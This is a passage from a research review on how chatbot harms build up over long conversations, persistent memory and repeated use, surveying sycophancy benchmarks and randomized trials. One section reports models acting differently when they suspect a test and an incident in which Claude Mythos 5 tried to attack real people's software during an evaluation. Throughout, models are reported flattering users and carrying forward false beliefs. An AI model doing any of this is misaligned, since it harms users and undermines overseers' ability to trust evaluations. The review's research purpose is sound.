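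These tests used one-sentence prompts, such as "Is the Earth flat?", on models without the safety training that current chatbots receive. The results show that the formula can predict the course of a single answer in a simple model, but not that it can predict the turn at which a modern chatbot will start to support a user's delusion. To test that, researchers would have to publish predictions for long conversations before running them, using models whose internal vectors they can read.

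### Replaying real conversations

Researchers can also take real conversations and have a different model write the replies, instead of writing the histories themselves. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu et al., 2026) did this with WildChat, a collection of anonymised conversations with ChatGPT. It tested for nine behaviours that could encourage attachment or dependence, such as flattery and presenting the chatbot as a replacement for human company. The test includes 969 opening messages and 229 conversations of two to five turns.

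At each turn of these conversations, the model being tested receives the real conversation up to that point and writes the next reply. Grok-4.7 had the lowest violation rate both on opening messages (13.8% of checks) and in the longer conversations (20.1%). GPT-6 Astra had the second-lowest rates, at 19.2% and 24.0%. All 15 models tested on both broke at least one rule in a larger share of conversations than of opening messages.

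Huang and colleagues deliberately chose conversations in which ChatGPT's first reply was clean and a later one broke a rule, so this rise is not evidence of drift. Selecting conversations this way can produce a rise even when the chatbot's failure rate is constant. Suppose a chatbot fails in 5% of its replies at every turn, and researchers collect 1,000 of its conversations, each five turns long. About 176 will have a clean first reply and at least one later failure. Among these, the failure rate is 0% at turn 1 and averages 27% over the next four turns.

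The effect should be weaker when a different model replies to the same messages, but it won't disappear, because the later messages are ones that led at least one chatbot to fail. The scoring also tends to raise the failure rate in longer conversations, because a model fails a check if any of its replies breaks the rule. If Grok-4.7 broke a rule in 13.8% of replies and failures were independent, it would fail 26% of checks after two replies, whereas its actual rate was 20.1%.

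The comparison between models is more informative, since they all received the same conversations. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 ranked fifth and sixth on opening messages but 11th and 14th in the longer conversations, mainly because they flattered users and imitated human speech far more often. Selection can't easily explain why these two models fell so far in the ranking.

To measure drift with real conversations, researchers should choose them without looking at how the chatbot behaved, or match each failed conversation with a successful one of similar length and subject. They can then send the model the same late message with the full history, with only the last two turns, and with no history. If failures are more common with the full history, the earlier turns caused the increase. Researchers would have to exclude messages that make no sense without the earlier turns.

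### Unrealistic users and models that suspect a test

When a simulated user writes the history, a change in that user can look like a change in the chatbot. For example, the simulated user may become more repetitive or dramatic as the conversation grows. Lu and colleagues used three different models as users, in case one behaved unusually, and had a person read every transcript to check that it seemed natural.

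People are not always good at recognizing real user messages. Huang and colleagues used language models to rewrite some of their real messages, then asked seven annotators to pick the real message from each pair. For rewrites that had passed an automated check for naturalness, the annotators were right only 29% of the time. Guessing would have given about 50%, so they probably noticed a difference but mistook it for a sign of authenticity. A message that looks typical may be more polished or more emotional than what users actually write.

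A better check is to compare simulated and real conversations on things researchers can count, such as message length, how often users change the subject and when they leave. Researchers should compare early and late turns separately, because a simulated user could be convincing at turn 3 and implausible at turn 40. Scripted messages have the added weakness that they don't change in response to the chatbot's replies. In the clinical-stage study, the child with the puppy thanks the chatbot for remembering the puppy's name "yesterday", whatever the chatbot has written.

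Models may also behave differently if they recognise a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema discusses Anthropic's analysis of the internal activity of its model Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, the analysis linked the model's awareness of being tested to a choice it made, compared with 32–36% for three other recent Claude models.

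The transcripts come from automated audits of the model's behaviour, so the 43% may not apply to ordinary chat tests. As cheema points out, Anthropic also gives little or no estimate of whether awareness of a test made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

Test awareness could distort the measured effect of length in either direction. A bare question about stopping medication may look like a test at turn 1 but seem genuine after 50 turns of ordinary conversation. If the model is more careful when it detects a test, its replies will appear to get worse with length. If the simulated user instead becomes less plausible as the conversation goes on, the model could become more likely to detect a test and answer carefully in later turns, which would hide real drift.

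For models that produce readable reasoning, researchers can record how often the reasoning mentions a test in each cell of the crossed experiment. If the rate is 10% after short histories and 60% after long ones, they can't attribute a difference in failures to length alone. Similar rates would be reassuring but not conclusive, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Reading a model's reasoning may also become less reliable. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026), the institute's tests indicate that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

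Researchers shouldn't discard a failure just because the model suspected a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's software during a security evaluation. In replications, the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. The paper recommends treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. A safe reply from a model that suspects a test is weaker evidence, because the model might have replied differently to a real user.

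## Testing memory and repeated sessions

Most tests of drift cover a single conversation, but heavy users have many. Some of the people whose logs Moore and colleagues analysed had hundreds within a few months. Earlier conversations don't add to the model's input unless the chatbot has persistent memory, in which case something a user wrote on Monday can change the reply on Friday.

### What survives the end of a conversation

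Persistent memory usually works by adding text. The software stores information about the user and puts it into the model's input when a new conversation begins. The stored text can take several forms:

- **Saved facts** are short statements, such as "is vegetarian". ChatGPT keeps them until the user deletes them, according to OpenAI.
- **Retrieved past chats** are passages from old conversations that the software selects because they seem relevant to the new one.
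- **Generated profiles** are descriptions of the user that a model writes from many chats. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* describes a background process in ChatGPT, called "dreaming", that picks out useful information from a user's history.
- **Summaries** replace old text with a shorter version, either of a whole conversation or of the part that no longer fits in the context window.

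Each form could make later replies more dangerous or safer.

| What survives | How it could raise risk | How it could lower risk |
|---|---|---|
| Saved fact | "Neighbours are spying on him" becomes the starting point for every new chat | "Has agreed to call his sister in a crisis" gives the chatbot something specific to suggest |
| Retrieved past chat | Old flattering replies return, and the model imitates them | An earlier mention of suicidal thoughts reappears next to an ambiguous request |
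| Generated profile | A guess about the user hardens into a diagnosis | A pattern over several weeks becomes visible, such as worsening sleep |
| Summary | The user's claim survives but the chatbot's objection does not | A warning sign outlasts the message that contained it |

*MemEvoBench* (2026), a set of tests for harmful memory, includes a user whose stored history mentions anxiety. The user now sleeps little without feeling tired and sometimes talks very fast. These can be signs of mania, but a chatbot that relies on the stored history may mistake them for more anxiety.

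### Sycophancy with real users' histories

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested models on real people's chat histories. For two weeks, 38 students at US colleges asked GPT-4.1 Mini whatever they would normally ask a chatbot. They sent an average of 90 messages each, and their histories averaged about 34,000 tokens.

The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten everyday conflicts, adapted from a Reddit forum where users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong. Each model replied with no history, with a student's full chats, and with a short memory profile drawn from those chats. It also replied after filler made up of unrelated synthetic conversations as long as the student's own. The table shows the share of sycophantic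 replies with no history, then the change in percentage points.

| Model | No history | Filler | Student's chats | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9 | +12 | +45 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +5 | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15 | +25 | No significant change |

Claude Sonnet 4 followed the same pattern as Gemini, with a rise of 2 points for the chats and 33 for the profile. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change with either.

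The filler contained nothing about the student, so any effect it had must come from the added text. For Gemini and GPT-4.1 Mini, filler had about the same effect as the student's own chats, which suggests that most of the chats' effect had little to do with the student. (Llama's figures are less reliable, because the researchers had to exclude 55% of the filler histories and 38% of the students' histories after they made the model produce gibberish.)

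The profiles are shorter than the chats they summarise, so the amount of text can't explain their much larger effect. But the profiles came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may have mattered more than the information in the profiles. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same instruction with another student's profile.

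The content of the history did matter for politics. When Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini explained policy issues, having the student's chats brought the explanations closer to the student's views only when the model could infer those views accurately.

### Memories, instructions and lost corrections

In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) compared how models answered questions after receiving either a whole chat or the notes that a commercial memory service had extracted from it. In each short synthetic chat, a simulated user expressed a mistaken belief or a dubious moral rule related to the question. The researchers counted how often a model that had answered correctly with no history switched to the wrong answer that the user's view implied.

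On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time when given the whole chat. When given notes from a memory service instead, it switched 41.2% of the time with Mem0, 34.3% with MemOS and 18.1% with Zep. On science and medical questions, the rate rose only from 1.1% to between 2.6% and 3.7%. Mem0's notes on the moral chats averaged 47 tokens, so a long context did not cause the increase.

The notes tended to include the user's claim but not the correction. With Mem0, sycophancy on moral questions was 43.7% when the chatbot in the original chat had supported the user and 42.1% when it had pushed back. If the user then accepted the criticism, the rate fell to 6.9%. This is worrying for someone with a delusion, because if they never accept the chatbot's repeated objections, the next conversation may begin with a record of only the belief.

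Bensal and colleagues also swapped the text and its surrounding instructions. The table shows sycophancy on moral questions, averaged over the three services where memories were used. The figure for the whole chat in its ordinary format comes from the main GPT-5.2 experiment.

| Text the model received | Ordinary chat format | Memory instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Whole chat | 5.7% | 21.4% |
| Extracted memories | 20.0% | 31.2% |

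Replacing the chat with memories added about 14 points, and changing only the instructions added about 16. Bensal and colleagues regard extracting memories as the main cause, but on these figures the instructions mattered just as much. A test that switches memory on measures both effects together. That is the right comparison for deciding whether a product is safe, but it doesn't show which part to fix.

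One possible fix is to store a summary of both sides of the conversation. This reduced Mem0's rate from 41.0% to 12.8% without hurting performance on a separate recall test. Bensal and colleagues expect the method to work less well over long periods because it has no way to reconcile new summaries with old ones.

### Why the benchmarks disagree

The highest failure rates come from *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which gave 18 models lists of 4 to 16 memories followed by a neutral question. The median model failed 97% of the sycophancy scenarios, and GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rate, at 59%.

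These figures don't mean that memory corrupts 97% of ordinary replies. The researchers used a search procedure to find scenarios that made models fail, and a model failed a scenario if any of its three replies was sycophantic. If replies failed independently, a rate of 69% per reply would be enough to produce 97%:

1 − (1 − 0.69)³ ≈ 0.97

The benchmark is more useful for comparing models and fixes. When Pulipaka and colleagues removed the memories, failures fell substantially, so the questions alone did not cause them. Letting through only memories that closely matched the question reduced sycophancy failures from 88% to 14%, but raised failures to use helpful memories from 20% to 97%.

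*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared models given no memory, the full dialogue or one of seven memory systems. On factual questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was sycophantic 18.7% of the time with no memory, 32.7% with the full dialogue and 32.0–42.7% with the memory systems. Most of the rise therefore appeared even with the full dialogue, unlike in Bensal and colleagues' experiment. The two benchmarks use different questions and dialogues, so the harm from extracting memories probably depends on what users say and how the chatbot originally responds.

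Old memories can also override newer ones. When a user's preference had changed, DeepSeek followed the outdated version 16.3% of the time with the full dialogue but 48.6% with a memory system called LightMem. A similar error could lead a chatbot to bring up a delusion with someone who has recovered from it and no longer wants to discuss it.

Better recall won't necessarily solve this. In tests of three memory systems with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, Xiang and colleagues found that 61–62% of errors occurred after the system had retrieved the relevant memory. According to OpenAI figures published by Windows Report, ChatGPT's recall of facts users had told it rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, but this doesn't show that it uses the information well.

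None of these four experiments tested the memory features built into consumer chatbots. As Jain and colleagues point out, companies don't offer those features through the API, so the effect sizes may not carry over to the ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini apps.

### Carrying a warning sign forward

A chatbot can remember a crisis and still fail to follow it up. In *Remembering Is Not Enough*, Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) built simulated users from the donated chat histories of 22 people. Each simulated user had 60 sessions with a Gemma 4 model that had persistent memory. Halfway through two-thirds of the simulations, the user had a crisis involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or severe anxiety.

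When the user never raised the crisis again, the assistant's replies lacked support that clinicians expected in 59% of the relevant sessions for suicidal thoughts, 61% for self-harm and 83% for anxiety. Most often, the assistant failed to follow up or to help plan the next steps. When users did raise the crisis again, the rates fell to 31%, 38% and 67%. The assistant was therefore less reliable when users didn't mention the crisis, which is when memory should be most useful.

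The study has no condition without memory, so it can't show whether memory helped or hurt. Its 14,256 simulations also include fewer than 14,256 independent cases, because Min and colleagues produced them by varying the tone, health knowledge, crisis and follow-up of the same 22 people.

In May 2026 OpenAI described a narrower approach called "safety summaries", which are short factual notes about earlier signs of danger that may matter in a later conversation. A separate model trained for safety reasoning writes them. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, currently suicide, self-harm or harm to others.

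On difficult tests in which risk became clear only across several conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI gives no baselines, so these gains are hard to interpret. A relative improvement of 39% could raise the share of safe self-harm responses from 20% to 28%, or from 70% to 97%.

The share of safe responses can't exceed 100%, so at most 72% of the self-harm responses (100 ÷ 1.39) and 66% of the harm-to-others responses (100 ÷ 1.52) were safe before the change. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to use earlier context more carefully, so the notes may not account for all of the improvement.

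The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factuality, across more than 4,000 evaluations. That factuality score could mean many small inaccuracies or a few serious ones. A note that gets a date wrong does little harm, but one that mistakes a novelist's fictional murder plot for a real plan could affect every sensitive conversation until the note expires.

### A test over 28 simulated days

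To measure what memory does, researchers can give the same simulated user the same conversations with memory on and with memory off, then send an identical final message:

1. Write a script with one new conversation per day, each about ten turns long.
2. Run it for 1, 7 or 28 days, with memory on and with memory off. Use a separate account for each run, so that one final message can't become a memory that influences the next.
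3. Open a new conversation, send the final message and grade the reply.
4. Add a reset arm, in which an account with memory on completes all 28 days and the researchers then erase everything it has stored before sending the final message.

One version of the script should test whether memory carries a false belief forward. For example, the user could talk about spying neighbours and finally write, "My neighbour waved at me this morning. What did he mean?" Another version should test whether memory carries a warning sign forward. The user could mention suicidal thoughts on the first day and later ask for help with a letter giving a cat to a sister. Researchers should analyse the two versions separately, because memory might increase failures in the first and reduce them in the second.

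Suppose that, in the false-belief version, the chatbot fails 5% of the time with memory off, regardless of the number of days. With memory on, it fails 7% of the time after one day, 12% after seven and 25% after 28. If resetting the memory after 28 days lowers the rate to 6%, the reset removes 19 of the 20 percentage points that memory had added.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Failures rise with memory on and fall after the reset | Stored memory carries the risk |
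| Failures rise with memory on and stay high after the reset | The reset missed something, or the accounts differ in another way |
| Failures are higher with memory on but the same after 1, 7 and 28 days | A single memory, or the instruction to personalise, is enough |
| Failures rise equally with memory on and off | Something still carries over when memory is off, or the model changed during the test |

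Researchers need about 430 runs in each of the seven arms to detect a difference between failure rates of 5% and 10%. Running all seven arms once takes 100 conversations before the final messages, so the whole experiment takes about 43,000.

The 28-day arm also contains 28 times as much conversation as the one-day arm. An extra arm with all 280 turns in a single day would separate the effect of repeated sessions from the effect of the total amount of conversation. Another arm, in which the account has memories of similar length from a different simulated user, would show how much of the effect comes from the added text and instructions.

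Researchers who build their own memory system can label each session with a simulated date, as Min and colleagues did. In a commercial app, a 28-day test takes 28 real days, and the company may update the model in the meantime. If researchers start the longer runs earlier, every account can receive its final message on the same day, from the same version of the model.

Resetting a commercial account also takes care. OpenAI warns that deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory saved from it. The same information may remain in the memory summary, archived chats, files or connected apps, and deletions can take time to take effect. Switching memory off may not be enough for the memory-off arms, because OpenAI describes its safety summaries as separate from long-term memory, and they might still be active.

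### Why temporary chats miss the effect

Testers often use ChatGPT's temporary chats to prevent one conversation from affecting the next. Kirgis and colleagues did so in their 20-turn tests, which was sensible for measuring drift within a conversation. But it meant they couldn't test memory, which they suspect helps reinforce delusions.

Temporary chats did not use memory at all when OpenAI introduced them, according to its announcement, *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*. Zahn (2026) reported in *ChatGPT* that this changed in August 2026. Users can now choose a personalised temporary chat, which can draw on existing memories. OpenAI explains that a temporary chat still doesn't create or update memories unless the user saves it as a regular chat. In a run of 28 temporary chats, nothing therefore carries over from one to the next, so a test made up entirely of them would find no build-up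 even if memory were dangerous.

The new option could still be useful for the final message. After 28 days of regular chats, researchers could send the message many times in personalised temporary chats without changing what the account has stored. Unpersonalised temporary chats from the same account would provide a comparison without memory. The researchers should use no custom instructions or plugins, because OpenAI says personalised temporary chats can use those too.

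### The privacy cost of tracking risk

To detect danger that develops over several conversations, a company has to keep a record of what people say at their worst moments. People who know this may decide not to mention suicidal thoughts. An error in that record is also harder to get rid of than an error in a reply, because starting a new chat doesn't remove it.

The main answer to this objection is that the notes can be narrow and short-lived. To recognise that a request is dangerous, a chatbot may need only a record that the user described a suicide plan on Tuesday, rather than the user's whole history. OpenAI's safety summaries follow this principle. Ordinary chats already stay in a user's history until the user deletes them, so a brief note adds little to what the company holds about most people.

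This is a good argument for narrow notes over general profiles, but it is less reassuring for people who delete their chats because they want no record. OpenAI's announcement doesn't say how long "a limited time" is, or whether users can read, correct or delete the notes. OpenAI's general policy, set out in its response to the New York Times' demands for user data, is to erase deleted chats within 30 days unless it has to keep them for legal or security reasons.

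To help decide how long such notes should last, researchers could use the 28-day test to compare notes that expire after one, seven and 28 days. If seven-day notes prevented nearly as many unsafe replies as 28-day notes, the company would have little reason to keep them longer. Safer replies would not prove that users were better off, though. In a month-long trial with real people, memory had no detectable effect on most of the user outcomes measured.

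## Running trials that control how much people use a chatbot

In the month-long trial, researchers randomly chose which participants' chatbots would remember earlier conversations. If participants had chosen for themselves, those who wanted memory might already have been lonelier or keener on chatbots, which could have explained any difference a month later. With random assignment and enough people, the groups contain similar mixes of lonely people, poor sleepers and cannabis users, and are also similar in ways nobody measured. Random assignment also rules out reverse causation, because a participant's loneliness can't affect which group they are put in.

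Random assignment only supports conclusions about whatever the researchers assigned, which differs between chatbot trials.

| What researchers assign | Example | What a difference between groups shows |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of chatbot | Flattering or neutral | Whether the chatbot's style affects people |
| Intensity | Five levels of warmth | How the effect changes as a behaviour gets stronger |
| Amount of use | None, or 30 minutes a day | Whether more use affects people |

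When people choose how long to talk to a chatbot, as they did in a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI, a link between minutes of use and loneliness has the same weaknesses as it would in a survey.

### Setting the intensity from inside the model

Hannah Rose Kirk of the University of Oxford and her colleagues ran the month-long trial for *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, which they first published in December 2025 and have since revised. They wanted to control how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its user through behaviour such as joking, claiming to have feelings or confiding in the user.

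Researchers usually put an instruction such as "be warm" in the system prompt, but users can undo this by asking the chatbot to behave differently. When simulated users did so, the behaviour of chatbots with such prompts shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale.

Kirk and colleagues instead changed the model's internal activations directly. They collected thousands of examples that paired a reply seeking a relationship with one avoiding it. A training process then found a list of numbers, called a steering vector, that made the warmer replies more likely when added to the activations at one layer of the model, and less likely when subtracted:

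steered activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

The trial set λ to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. At 0, the model (Meta's Llama 3.1 70B) behaved as usual. At 1 it was warmest, and at −1 it was cold and formal. Asking the steered model to change its manner had little effect, with shifts of less than 0.25 points even at stronger settings than the trial used.

In a preliminary study, 297 people rated the chatbot as more relationship-seeking in roughly equal steps as λ rose, and its replies stayed about as coherent. But the model's average score on sycophancy tests also rose, from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5. People who received more warmth in the trial therefore probably also received more flattery, and the results can't separate the effects of the two.

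### What four weeks of conversations did

The trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults, who resembled the national population in age, gender and race. They talked to their assigned chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The trial also randomised whether they discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the chatbot had memory. In a companion study, another 1,506 people had a single session and answered follow-up questions roughly a month later.

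The table compares people whose chatbot had a positive λ with people whose chatbot had a negative λ. The first four outcomes use scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Average difference with a warmer chatbot | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 points | Difference fell from 11 points to 4 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 points | Rose in all groups, faster with warmer chatbots |
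| Feeling understood by the chatbot | +10.3 points | Fell in all groups, faster with warmer chatbots |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points | Measured only at the start and end |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations | Measured only at the start and end |

Appeal and attachment both peaked at λ = 0.5, and people liked the warmest chatbot less. These results fit poorly with a formula that simply multiplies turns by intensity, which would assign the highest dose to the warmest chatbot. The peak is also close to the behaviour of commercial products. On a test of 100 models, Kirk and colleagues found that the median model released in 2025 was about as relationship-seeking as their own model at λ = 0.28.

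The gap in engagement narrowed because people gradually became less engaged with the warmer chatbots and more engaged with the colder ones. Because chatbots were assigned at random, the gaps at the first and twentieth sessions are both fair estimates of the effect of intensity.

The overall rise in sadness is harder to attribute to repeated use. The question was about conversations being "finished this week", and most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot altogether, so they may have been reacting to the end of the study. That doesn't explain why sadness rose faster with warmer chatbots, since everyone's access ended at the same point.

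Kirk and colleagues measured emotional health with questionnaires on depression, anxiety and well-being. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of a warmer chatbot ran from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so the trial rules out all but a very small average effect. For social health, which covered loneliness and social connection, the estimate was 0.04, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.10. Topic had a slightly larger effect than warmth. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than those who discussed policy.

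Memory had no detectable effect on emotional health, social health or the chatbot's appeal, even though participants noticed it. When asked whether the chatbot seemed to remember earlier conversations, participants whose chatbot had memory gave an average rating of 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 for those whose chatbot had none. Memory made the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend, by 3 points. One possible reason for the weak effects is that warmth can create an impression of memory. Among chatbots without memory, the warmer versions scored 13 points higher on the question about remembering earlier conversations.

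All these results apply to light use. Twenty conversations of five to ten minutes total 100 to 200 minutes. Allan Brooks spent 300 hours with ChatGPT, about 90 times the upper figure.

### Number needed to harm

People who develop an addiction can want something more while enjoying it less. To look for this pattern, Kirk and colleagues estimated trends in how much each participant liked the chatbot and how sad they felt when the week's conversations ended. For 23% of participants, liking fell while sadness rose, which the researchers called a dependency profile.

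They reported the effect of warmth on this profile as a number needed to harm, the number of people who must receive an exposure for one additional person to be affected:

number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (risk with the exposure − risk without it)

About one more person showed the profile for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, a difference of 4.3 percentage points. The reported odds ratio implies that about 25% of people with relationship-seeking chatbots showed the profile, against 21% with relationship-avoiding ones. The difference was larger between people who discussed personal matters with a relationship-seeking chatbot and people who discussed policy with a relationship-avoiding one. Roughly 27% of the first group showed the profile, against 18% of the second, or one more person for every 11.

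The figure of 23 is imprecise. Judging by its reported p-value, the 95% interval runs from about 12 to infinity, so the data are only just incompatible with no effect. The figure of 11 is more precise, with an interval from about 7 to 34. "Harm" is also a strong word here, because the classification depended only on the direction of each trend. Someone whose sadness rose slightly and whose enjoyment fell slightly would count as harmed, and no clinician assessed whether anyone was dependent.

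The number needed to harm also depends on who is exposed. In the earlier example, where heavy use endangered only a vulnerable 1% of users, the number would be 5 for vulnerable people but about 500 for all users. It is best to report the population, the comparison and the length of use with the number, since it can change with any of them.

### One session compared with twenty

Comparing the four-week trial with the single-session study gives the most direct evidence on the amount of use. At the end, participants could spend extra, unpaid time saying goodbye to the chatbot. After a month, 44% did so. The odds were about twice as high as after a single session, which implies that about 28% of the single-session group said goodbye. People who had used the chatbot for a month also expressed more interest in AI companionship.

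However, the researchers did not randomly assign people to one session or to a month. Both groups came from the same recruitment pool, but people who sign up for 20 conversations may like chatbots more than people who sign up for one. Adjusting for their earlier answers corrects only for differences that those answers captured. The four-week group also completed many more surveys, including weekly questions about attachment, which may have encouraged people to think of the chatbot as something to miss. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison can't establish cause.

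A slightly stronger argument comes from comparing the effects of warmth measured within each study. A month with a warmer chatbot increased people's intention to seek AI companionship by 5.8 points, while a single session had no detectable effect a month later (1.3 points). Both estimates come from random assignment, so an existing fondness for chatbots would largely cancel out within each study. But the people who volunteered for a month might have been more susceptible to warmth. The result is a good reason to suspect that repetition matters, but to confirm it, researchers would have to recruit people willing to accept either schedule and assign them to one at random.

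### Sycophantic and neutral chatbots

Other trials hold the schedule fixed and vary the kind of chatbot. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal dilemmas in 12 sessions over three weeks. Each session lasted 7 to 20 turns, so people who completed them all had 84 to 240 turns in total.

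People with the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than people with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with others. For the same number of sessions, a more flattering chatbot had a worse effect, as the idea of dose predicts. But satisfaction was measured weekly, and the group without a chatbot took only the first and last surveys, so we can't tell from this result whether even a neutral chatbot lowers satisfaction, or whether 240 turns do more damage than 84.

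Ibrahim and colleagues also found that people felt slightly more understood by the sycophantic and neutral chatbots as the weeks passed, but that feeling declined in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. The two trials used different models and topics, so repeated use may not change people's feelings in the same direction for every chatbot.

### Ten minutes a day with a companion

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) came closer to assigning an amount of use. They had 183 people spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games such as Wordle. Participants uploaded time-stamped screenshots as proof, and both groups averaged 6.6 days a week.

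At the end of the trial, the groups did not differ detectably in loneliness, social health or the reported effect on their relationships. Replika users had a stronger desire for company and support after one and two weeks, but not after three. Four weeks after the trial, 22% of the Replika group said they had continued using it, while 62% of the word-game group had kept playing.

This result is mildly reassuring about using a chatbot for ten minutes a day. But with 155 people completing the trial, it had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference was about 0.45 standard deviations or more, which is 4.5 points on the 20-item loneliness scale if the standard deviation is 10. The comparison group also spent the time alone with a screen. That works for testing whether a chatbot is worse than a word game, but a test of whether chatbot use replaces time with friends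 should leave the comparison group free to see friends.

The choice of comparison can determine whether a chatbot looks helpful. The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial with 296 new students. Each day, one group texted another student, one chatted with a supportive chatbot and one wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Only the students who texted another person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal.

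Much larger trials can find effects that these would miss. Fortune (2026) reported on an experiment from CESifo, a Munich-based economic research network, that followed 12,365 French adults for 28 days. The findings suggest that talking to a chatbot can leave people lonelier, even though they think the conversation went better than one with a human would have. An experiment with about 6,000 people in each of two groups can detect a difference of 0.05 standard deviations, or about half a point on the 20-item scale. In a trial of that size, how much loneliness rose is more informative than whether the rise was statistically significant.

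### Two weeks without AI

Researchers can also take chatbots away from people who already use them. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) assigned 625 ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device.

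Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group (95% interval roughly 0.01 to 0.19). That is about one point on the 20-item scale, far less than would count as a reliable change in one person's score. The 14-day group also saw people in person more often and felt more supported. The researchers found no significant effect on working time, emotional state or general well-being.

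Most participants (84%) used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, so the benefit probably did not come from giving up a chatbot they treated as a friend. Some said they had asked relatives or colleagues questions they would normally have asked ChatGPT. If a chatbot makes people lonelier by replacing such conversations, counting flattering replies would miss the harm. Measuring minutes or days of use might capture it better.

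People who used AI for longer each day did not benefit more from giving it up. Those who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did, which might suggest that months of use matter more than daily minutes. But neither daily time nor account age was randomly assigned. Daily time was also self-reported, so errors in people's estimates may have hidden a link between daily use and benefit.

Participants knew whether they were giving up AI for one day or 14, and people who expected to benefit may have rated their social lives more generously. More people also dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the 14-day group (14%), perhaps because the bonus for complying was $5.71 rather than $80. If the people who left the one-day group were 0.4 standard deviations less lonely than those who stayed, and the 14-day group's dropouts were typical of their group, the missing answers could explain the whole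 effect. Zhao and colleagues got a similar estimate after adjusting for dropout using what they knew about participants, but this can't correct for changes that nobody recorded.

Two weeks after the trial, the 14-day group was still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely. They reported using AI less than the other group, but the usage data some of them shared showed no significant difference. The lasting benefit could therefore have come from using AI less or from renewed contact with other people.

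How long participants go without a chatbot affects what a study can detect. For *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), ten knowledge workers in South Korea kept diaries while they gave up language models for four working days. That is long enough to record disruption at work, but loneliness might change more slowly. In the two-week trial, the difference in time spent socialising grew as the days passed.

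### A trial with four daily limits

A trial with only two amounts of use can't show whether the first ten minutes a day matter more than the last thirty. The following design compares four amounts:

1. Recruit adults who already use chatbots for one to two hours a day, and confirm this with a week of usage logs.
2. Randomly assign each person a limit of 0, 10, 30 or 60 minutes a day for 28 days. Nobody has to use the full allowance.
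3. Give everyone with an allowance the same version of the same chatbot, with the same memory setting, and block other chatbots on their phones and computers.
4. Log minutes and turns, and save transcripts from participants who consent.
5. Measure loneliness, sleep and time spent with other people at the start, every week and on day 28. Use the difference in loneliness between the 0-minute and 60-minute groups as the main result, and register this choice in advance.
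6. Remove the limits, then repeat the measurements after two, four and twelve weeks.

Participants in every group should receive the same pay, so that pay doesn't give one group an extra reason to drop out. Researchers should also analyse people in the group they were assigned to, even if they exceeded their usage limit. The loneliest people may find a limit hardest to keep, and excluding them would make strict limits look more effective than they are.

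Actual use will differ from the limits. The averages in this table are invented.

| Daily limit | Most that anyone could use in 28 days | Average daily use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 0 hours | 4 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 4.7 hours | 10 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 14 hours | 26 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 28 hours | 48 minutes |

The first and last groups differ by 44 minutes rather than 60. If the 60-minute group ended up 0.11 standard deviations lonelier, the estimated effect of a full hour would be 0.11 × 60 ÷ 44 = 0.15 standard deviations. This assumes that each extra minute has the same effect, and that the limits affect loneliness only by changing chatbot use. The second assumption fails if people resent a strict limit.

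To detect a difference of d standard deviations with 80% power, researchers need roughly

people per group = 15.7 ÷ d²

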